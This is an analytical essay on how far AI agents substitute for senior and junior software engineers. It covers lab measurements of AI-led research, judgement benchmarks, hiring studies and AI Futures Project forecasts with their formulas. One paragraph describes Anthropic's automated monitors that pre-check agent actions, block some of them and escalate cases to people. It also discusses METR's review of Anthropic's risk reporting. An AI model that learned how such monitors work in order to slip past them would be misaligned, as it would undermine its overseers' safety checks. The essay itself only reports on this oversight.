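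Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes Claude as driving this work, but when an AI "leads" at AL4, a person still decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result. Most companies treat human developers in much the same way. A median developer gets a task from someone else, completes most of it alone and has a colleague approve the change, which would count as AL4. An AI could therefore replace a median developer without reaching AL5, provided it needed no more correction than the developer did.

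Claude models did the rating, using internal records such as Slack messages. This could bias the result upwards. A model might rate work by similar models too generously. Agents also record nearly everything they do, whereas an engineer may settle a question in a conversation or while walking home, so the records may include the agent's contribution but not the engineer's. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Epoch also calls its own ratings on the scale quite subjective.

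The share of work led by AI, even if measured accurately, could rise without people handing over any of their old work. A team might do 100 tasks a month, one of them led by AI. If people keep doing the other 99 and agents take on 34 additional tasks, AI leads 35 of 134, or 26%. Some of the real increase probably happened this way, since Anthropic says its staff use Claude for tools and overdue repairs that they would otherwise have skipped. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still large, and a constant bias in the rating wouldn't explain it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures themselves.

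People can't supervise all of this closely. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review and passed about 50 cases to people. These systems check for dangerous behaviour rather than code quality, but they are another part of supervision that engineers have largely handed to machines.

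OpenAI used Epoch's list to sort the text that its researchers' agents produced. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were writing more of every kind of text, and their output for technical help and monitoring training runs had grown notably. OpenAI measured 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, though an hour of agent work may not be equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year.

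High-level planning remained a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. That share may understate their role in planning, because an agent could make an important decision in one sentence and then write 10,000 lines of code to carry it out. But OpenAI says directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand a project, pause it or release a model.

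### Can AI choose the next step?

Anthropic says people's remaining advantage is judgement, or "research taste", which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. The case for keeping top-tier engineers depends heavily on whether AI can learn this judgement.

Anthropic ran a limited test of whether Claude could choose better next steps than its researchers. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude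 Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, which is five months newer, won 64%.

Anthropic chose these cases because the researcher had made a poor decision, so the comparison favours the models. A much weaker player could probably improve on most of a chess master's 129 worst moves. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's choices only about 20% of the time.

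Together, the two results allow a rough estimate of how a model would do on ordinary decisions. If a share $d$ of a researcher's decisions are poor, and the two percentages hold in general, the model makes the better choice in a share

$$0.64d + 0.20(1-d)$$

of all cases. This is more than half only if $d$ is above 0.68, meaning that the researcher chooses badly more than two-thirds of the time. The calculation is a little unfair to the model, because when a researcher has already made the best choice, a model that proposes the same thing can't beat it. Still, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same cases, although a Claude model was again the judge.

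Agents have done better when their choices could be scored. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the best method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

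*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a better test of judgement in designing experiments, because it separates judgement from coding. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the person or model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 for the same result.

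The models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would close a 2.3-fold gap in less than four months, so they probably passed the best human attempts around the middle of 2026. The best attempts are a high standard, although the recruited experts may not be as good as the leading researchers at an AI company. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI's judgement can exceed an expert's. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the questions, so the results don't show whether AI can judge which questions are worth asking.

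A similarly named benchmark, TASTE, comes closer to that choice. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, and kept 92 pairs for which there was a reasonably clear preference. Other researchers agree with the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that.

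The human raters weren't very consistent either. Before they discussed their scores and Anthropic dropped the less confident ones, they agreed with other researchers 53% of the time, which is close to chance. So the benchmark measures whether a model shares a particular group's preferences, and nobody knows which proposals would have produced better research. A team may not know for a year whether it picked the right project, and it will never see how the rejected projects would have gone.

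### What engineers keep

In October, Epoch AI answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research. Similarly, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

Anthropic argues that this matters less than it seems to. Great new ideas in AI are years apart, and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which agents do very well. AI may also acquire taste in time, just as it learned to explain jokes. The first argument is a reason to expect faster progress, but it doesn't make the people who choose what to work on less valuable. Anthropic says its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.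 These compete for the same computing power, so somebody still has to choose well between them.

Engineers may find it harder to keep that judgement if they no longer do the work it depends on. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. In Naur's terms, an engineer who only approves changes has fewer chances to build a theory of the program.

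Engineers also ask one another for less help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got better at finding the faults, and one team has stopped holding office hours. The experts on those teams have more time for their own projects, but newer colleagues have fewer chances to watch an expert diagnose a problem.

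## 2022 to 2026: what hiring and employment show about junior and senior engineers

Employers have a reason to hire fewer engineers at a given level if AI substitutes for them, and to hire more or pay them more if AI complements them. Hiring and pay are therefore evidence of how AI affects each level, and probably better evidence than surveys, because hiring mistakes cost employers money. But companies also hire less when borrowing is expensive, when they are overstaffed, or when they expect AI to do the work next year.

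### How higher productivity can raise or lower headcount

Suppose a company's 100 engineers deliver 100 features a year. AI doubles each engineer's output, and the company halves its prices. The company then needs 60 engineers if customers buy 120 features a year, and 150 if they buy 300.

The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, $\varepsilon$, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If AI multiplies output per engineer by $A$ and the price falls in proportion, sales grow by a factor of $A^{\varepsilon}$ and the number of engineers changes by a factor of

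$$A^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If output per engineer doubles, headcount falls by 29% when the elasticity of demand for software is 0.5 and rises by 41% when it is 1.5. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) think employment is more likely to rise in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

Total headcount can also hide a shift between levels. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, write the number of engineers a company needs at one level as

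$$L = \frac{mT}{a}$$

where $T$ is the company's total number of software tasks, $m$ is the share that goes to that level, and $a$ is the number of tasks each engineer there completes. A company with 100 tasks, one per engineer, might give 40 to juniors and 60 to seniors. AI then doubles both the number of tasks and everyone's output, but seniors use it for routine coding they once delegated, so the juniors' share falls to 20%. The company still needs 100 engineers, but only 20 of them are juniors.

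### Young developers on the payroll

The best-known evidence of harm to junior workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. In this data, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025.

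Their main result covers all occupations, divided into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from companies hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, as one would expect if AI were substituting for workers.

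Other possible causes include the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic, and a 2022 US tax change that stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap barely changed when they controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects effects on industries that make goods, so it may not capture what happened to software. The gap also remained when they removed technology companies and computer occupations from the data.

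This supports the general finding but not the 20% figure for developers, because it leaves developers out. Over-hiring and the tax change could still explain much of their decline. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February reply to critics, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that the fall among young developers has various causes.

The general finding has weaknesses too. The main estimate falls from 18 percentage points to nine after accounting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also only about two points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the ADP data. And when companies hire less for any reason, young people suffer most because they are the ones looking for a first job.

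### Comparing companies that adopted AI with those that didn't

Interest rates affect companies whether or not they use AI, so comparing adopters with other companies helps separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so.

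Junior employment followed the same trend at companies that adopted AI and at other companies until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other companies. As in the ADP data, this decline came from slower hiring. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. The adopters also removed tasks that AI could do from their job ads for junior posts, but not for senior ones.

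AI is unlikely to have been doing many junior developers' jobs when the decline in junior hiring began, because in 2023 the best model could repair only 2% of the faults in SWE-bench. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over. If those companies expected too much, they may start hiring juniors again.

Companies that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring. To deal with this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates on which 5,414 companies reviewed their contracts with GitHub. All of them were already customers when GitHub launched Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Large companies need lawyers, security staff and buyers to approve new software, and a contract review brings these people together anyway. The review dates were set before Copilot went on sale, so they had nothing to do with how keen a company was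 on AI. A company with a review in March could easily buy Copilot months before a similar one with a review in November.

A year after a contract review, companies were hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff per month than companies still waiting for theirs. The reviewed companies were only about 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot, so if the reviews mattered only because of Copilot, its effect on the companies that bought it must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly hiring at those companies fell by 29%, but the 95% interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The 7.6% estimate is much more precise. Reviews before Copilot existed had no effect on technical hiring, and the later ones had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which makes a general hiring freeze an unlikely explanation.

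The fall was concentrated among juniors whose jobs were mostly coding. Companies that adopted Copilot because of a review hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers. Their hiring of experienced software engineers didn't clearly change, and neither did junior hiring in technical jobs with less coding, such as systems engineering. Companies also became choosier about experienced engineers. New hires at this level had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were more likely to have a higher degree. Companies filled about 13% fewer of these posts from outside and the same number from within. That would make sense if knowing the organisation is the part of the job AI does worst.

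This is the strongest evidence that AI reduces demand for junior engineers. It is surprising because juniors seemed to gain most from Copilot in the early trials, but a tool that makes juniors faster can still reduce demand for them if it does even more to help senior engineers work without them. Even the 29% fall, though, amounts to less than 0.2% of a typical company's staff per quarter, and separations did not clearly rise. Raymond and Dillon estimate that changes in the wider economy account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Their data also end in mid-2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions, so the study provides little evidence about coding agents.

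### Why job advertisements point the other way

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) dispute the claim that AI has eliminated entry-level jobs, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blame interest rates instead. Their main evidence, as summarised in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), is that advertisements for junior and senior posts in occupations exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, months before ChatGPT. Google sells AI and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reached a similar one. It found that advertisements for exposed occupations were already declining before ChatGPT, that the gap between these and other occupations stopped growing after 2023, and that junior posts did no worse than senior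 ones.

These results count against the idea that AI caused the whole slowdown. They are weaker evidence that juniors have been unaffected, because one advertisement may lead to fifty hires or none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may encourage employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. Both analyses also combine programmers with many other occupations. Raymond and Dillon found a clear fall only in jobs that were both junior and heavy on coding, and an average over all exposed jobs could easily miss such a fall.

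The studies also disagree about when any effect began. Hosseini and Lichtinger put it at the start of 2023. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for changes in each company's overall employment, they found a significant decline only from 2024. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared the number of American coders with what it would have been if coders had kept the same share of jobs in every industry. The Decoder reports that a gap opened between the two in mid-2024. A 2024 start is easier to explain by what AI could do at the time, although companies may well have acted on their expectations of AI before then.

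### How many engineers companies employ

The total number of programmers has not yet fallen. Crane and Soto found that coder employment grew about 4.8% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards. After adjusting for industry, they put the slowdown at about three percentage points. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, employment has been roughly flat since late 2022. Elsewhere it has stayed close to its old trend, perhaps because businesses such as banks and manufacturers still want a lot of software built.

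The United States had about 1.7 million software developer jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The median salary was $135,980, the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $82,460, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $214,670. These figures don't separate junior from senior staff, and pay also varies by industry.

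There is little sign in pay data that employers value juniors less. In the ADP data, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference later shrank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may be because companies stopped hiring lower-paid juniors, which would raise the average. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so it is a poor guide to what companies offer top engineers.

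Recent figures for hiring and vacancies are mixed:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Engineering vacancies at technology companies worldwide | Up 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 2.5% in the year to November 2026 |
| Software engineers hired in the US | 113,000 in the year to April 2026, against 239,000 at the 2022 peak |
| Engineers hired by large technology companies | Down 11% since 2019 |
| New graduates hired by large technology companies, in any job | Down 65% since 2019 |

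The first two rows come from Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026), and the last two from the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported in IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard*. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) is more positive about vacancies. It reported in October that US software listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles.

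Comparing with 2022 exaggerates the fall, because 2022 was the height of the boom. SignalFire avoids this by comparing with 2019, although a company that hired too many people in 2021 might still need fewer new hires than usual several years later. Overall hiring at the large companies fell 25%, so engineers did better than most of their colleagues. SignalFire's head of research attributes this to an almost endless backlog of software that companies want, which is the case of elastic demand. But the share of engineers who specialise in front-end work, the parts of a program that users see, fell by about a quarter between early 2022 and early 2026, as AI made it easier for other engineers to do that work.

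### What companies did, and the reasons they gave

Financial Express reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said it was not hiring more engineers because coding agents had made its existing ones more productive. Salesforce reports that in April 2026 each developer completed 50.8% more work items and submitted 79% more pull requests than a year earlier, though work items can vary in size.

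If Salesforce has as many engineers as before and each does 50% more work, the company's total output has also grown by 50%. So it found uses for the extra work but did not need more people to do it. AI has replaced engineers Salesforce might otherwise have hired, but none it already had. A hiring freeze like this mostly hurts job seekers, many of whom are juniors.

Layoffs are harder to interpret. Free Times' *Experienced Software Engineers Remain in Demand as AI-Driven Layoffs Target Junior Talent* (2026) links several large cuts to AI tools that write code, but the details it gives only partly support that:

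| Company | Jobs cut | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8,000, about 10% of staff | Restructuring to fund AI infrastructure |
| Oracle | About 21,000 in a year | Rolling out AI across its cloud and database products |
| Fiverr | 250, about 30% of staff | Moving to an "AI-first" way of operating |

Meta's cuts helped pay for its spending on AI, and it might have needed them even if AI couldn't write code. Fiverr's cuts come closest to replacing workers with AI, but it is a small company. None of the companies' figures separate engineers from the other staff who left. Companies also have a reason to cite AI when they cut jobs, since investors may prefer a modern strategy to an admission that managers hired too many people.

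The AI companies would be the most informative case, because they have the best agents and employ many top engineers. SignalFire's group of twelve large companies includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Software engineers made up 55% of the group's new hires in 2025, up from 46% in 2019, so the group still wanted engineers even as its overall hiring shrank. But the figures combine all twelve companies, some far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, and don't cover late 2026. They don't show whether the leading AI companies were still recruiting experienced engineers by then, or on what terms. Even continued recruitment wouldn't rule out the Automated Coder milestone, since a company might value its AI above its engineers and still want more of both.

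### Demand now and expectations about later

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its growth forecast for software developers and testers, but still expects their number to rise. It had projected growth of 15%, or 287,900 jobs, between 2024 and 2034. Its August 2026 projection, for 2025 to 2035, is 10%, or 185,400 jobs, compared with 3% for all occupations. The Bureau expects demand for software for AI, robotics and security to support this growth, so it is in effect assuming that demand is elastic.

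Enrolment in US computing courses fell in 2026, which suggests that young people expect fewer or worse jobs in programming, and perhaps that they have noticed how hard recent graduates find it to get one. Someone who starts a four-year degree that autumn won't look for a full-time job until about 2030, so the decision depends on a guess about what AI will be able to do by then. News of layoffs and of AI's latest successes can easily affect that guess, so the drop in enrolment doesn't show that employers have stopped needing engineers.

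Lower enrolment will make later employment figures harder to interpret. If fewer people graduate in computing around 2030, companies will employ fewer young developers even if they want as many as before. Starting salaries would help to show the cause, since a shortage of graduates should push them up and a lack of demand should hold them down.

Companies that stop hiring juniors are taking a similar gamble. Because they aren't training juniors now, they will have fewer experienced engineers of their own in five or ten years. That will matter little if AI can do experts' work by then, but otherwise companies will be competing for a limited number of experts, who will become more expensive.

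## 2026: forecasts of full substitution, and what moved them

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly forecast when AI will be able to replace expert engineers, and has explained each change of mind. Its dates moved later at the end of 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. The table shows the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead, meaning the dates by which each thought the milestone was as likely as not to have arrived:

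| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | – | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | – | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | – | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

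### Why the dates moved

In December 2025 the group switched to a new model of AI progress. They now assumed that, before AI could fully automate coding, it would speed up research less than they had previously thought. Lifland's date moved later by about two years, even though it was now for the Automated Coder, a somewhat easier milestone than the Superhuman Coder.

By April, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. METR's revised task collection showed a steeper trend, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 followed it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, according to AI Futures. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. On an exponential trend, that change alone brings the date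 forward by about six months, though it reflects a new opinion about what the job requires rather than measured progress.

The group also compares events with its *AI 2027* scenario. In April it judged that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which would mean an Automated Coder in 2028. A critic on Second Thoughts objected that this score mostly reflected benchmark results and data centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Uplift is surely more relevant to whether AI can replace engineers. But AI companies' revenue later exceeded the scenario's forecast, so customers evidently found the products useful.

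In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two methods to the group's time-horizon extrapolation, one based on uplift and the other on revenue. All three gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, but he chose the inputs for each, and the group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The forecasts were also very uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland gave more weight to possible mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of suitable training data. All the August forecasts assume that companies move as fast as the technology allows, so a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown wouldn't prove them wrong.

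### The uplift model

The simplest of the August methods needs only three numbers. It assumes that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is $u_0$ today, the gain doubles every $d$ months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $u^*$, the wait in months is

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo put uplift at 2x in August 2026, the doubling time at five months and the threshold at 20x. The gain, which is uplift minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19$, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, the doublings take 21 months and end in May 2028. The group's full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI automates more of the work, which helps explain why Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier.

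Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Input changed | Doublings | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.5x | 5.2 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | March 2030 |
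| Threshold is 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Threshold is 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters most. If it is twice as long, the wait also doubles, adding 21 months. If today's gain is twice as large, the wait shortens by only one doubling time, or five months. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x adds less than four months, though the threshold looks like the most speculative of the three estimates. Today's uplift makes a big difference only if it is close to 1x, because the gain then has to grow from almost nothing.

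Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between conflicting evidence. The 1.04x comes from METR's late-2025 trial, which probably underestimated the uplift, and the 4x comes from Anthropic's staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives guesses of about 1.55x for all research and development work and 1.75x for research engineering. Kwa calculates a higher figure from the amount of code. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and AI multiplied their code output by eight, one standard economic formula gives an uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or 2.8x. But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, useful output only quadruples and the formula gives 2x.

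The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for other researchers' opinions.

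The group argues that staff could overestimate uplift without affecting the doubling time much, unless the exaggeration grew. That is true if they always exaggerate the gain in the same proportion, but the first figure, Anthropic's 1.25x, may have been wrong about there being any gain at all. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 1.25x as fast when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake, the true gain started at zero or below, so no doubling time can be calculated from it.

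The model also assumes that the last parts of the job are no harder to automate than the first. But the last 5% of the work, which people could still be doing at 20x, would probably include the vague requirements and difficult design decisions that agents currently handle worst.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR then tried to measure the pace of AI progress directly. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing staff. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

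The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

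METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had contributed a lot when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that explaining the speed-up could help others go faster. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out.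 Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much".

METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, even though METR also relies on the company's cooperation, which some critics think makes it a weak check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

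### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose algorithms normally account for a share $s$ of progress and compute keeps growing as before. To multiply total progress by $a$, researchers must improve algorithms

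$$1 + \frac{a-1}{s}$$

times as fast. If $a$ is 2 and $s$ is between a half and two-thirds, that is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is Cotra's estimate. She widens this to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty about AI's contribution.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms improve only with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported similar uplift in informal polls, up to 12x in October, but METR considered those answers very weak evidence.

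A tenfold uplift for researchers would suggest that AI is getting close to Kokotajlo's 20x, although his threshold is for coding alone. But Cotra's calculation is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If Anthropic's progress is 1.3 times its earlier rate, the same formula implies that researchers are working only 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast, before any allowance for harder ideas. If progress is three times the earlier rate, the figure is 16 to 25 times. METR's evidence is therefore compatible with an uplift not much above Redwood's guess, or with one already above Kokotajlo's threshold.

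### Replacing researchers as well as coders

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher standard than the Automated Coder. A company could prefer AI to its coders while people still chose which experiments to run. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also make those choices, and it is measured against the best researchers in the world, not just the company's own staff. It would therefore do much of a top-tier engineer's work at an AI company, and presumably the coding as well.

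In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave only a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's report was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. In December 2025 they had assumed that AI would speed up research only modestly before it could fully automate coding, an assumption that now looked wrong.

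They then tried several ways of projecting the new data:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent progress in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's index of how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid 2028 |

These results agree fairly well, but they depend heavily on about a year of data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress in that year was unusually fast for temporary reasons, most of these dates are too early. The full model gives a later date when its runs must also match a 1.2x speed-up in May.

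Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecast timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after paying too little attention to what AI companies had been telling them for months.

### Amodei's six to twelve months

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models might do most or all of software engineers' work within 6 to 12 months. By early December, nearly 11 of those 12 months had passed.

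At Anthropic, he was right about writing code but not about the whole job. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's contributions in September, but in August it led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. Outside the AI companies, there is even less evidence that engineers are handing over most of their work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed about two-thirds of pull requests in the spring.

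According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Amodei had earlier predicted that AI would write 90% of code between June and September 2025, and essentially all of it by about March 2026. Going by Anthropic's published figures, the 90% prediction came true at his own company about a year late. If his January prediction is also a year late, models will be doing most or all of engineers' work between mid-2027 and early 2028. But engineers were still needed for nearly everything else when AI was writing 90% of the code, so the rest of the job may well take longer.

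### The case for later dates

Redwood was responding to a more ambitious prediction by Anthropic, which told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood took this to include automating AI research and most remote white-collar work. In late 2025, Redwood thought this had about a 6% chance of happening by early 2027.

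To make the prediction easier to test, Redwood worked out what would have to happen along the way:

| Deadline | What the prediction seemed to require | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8x as fast | Redwood later guessed 1.75x; Anthropic's staff said 4x for their work |
| September 2026 | Research engineers work 5x as fast | Cotra inferred about 10x for researchers, with great uncertainty |
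| October or November 2026 | AI can usually build massive, easily checked programs from scratch | Redwood found time horizons of a month to several years on checkable tasks by March |
| December 2026 | AI fully automates research engineering | No fully autonomous work in Anthropic's August measurements |

The first three requirements were roughly met, and perhaps exceeded, but nothing published suggests that the last one was. This supports Redwood's argument that AI could do very well on benchmarks for some time, possibly a few years, before it could fully automate engineering.

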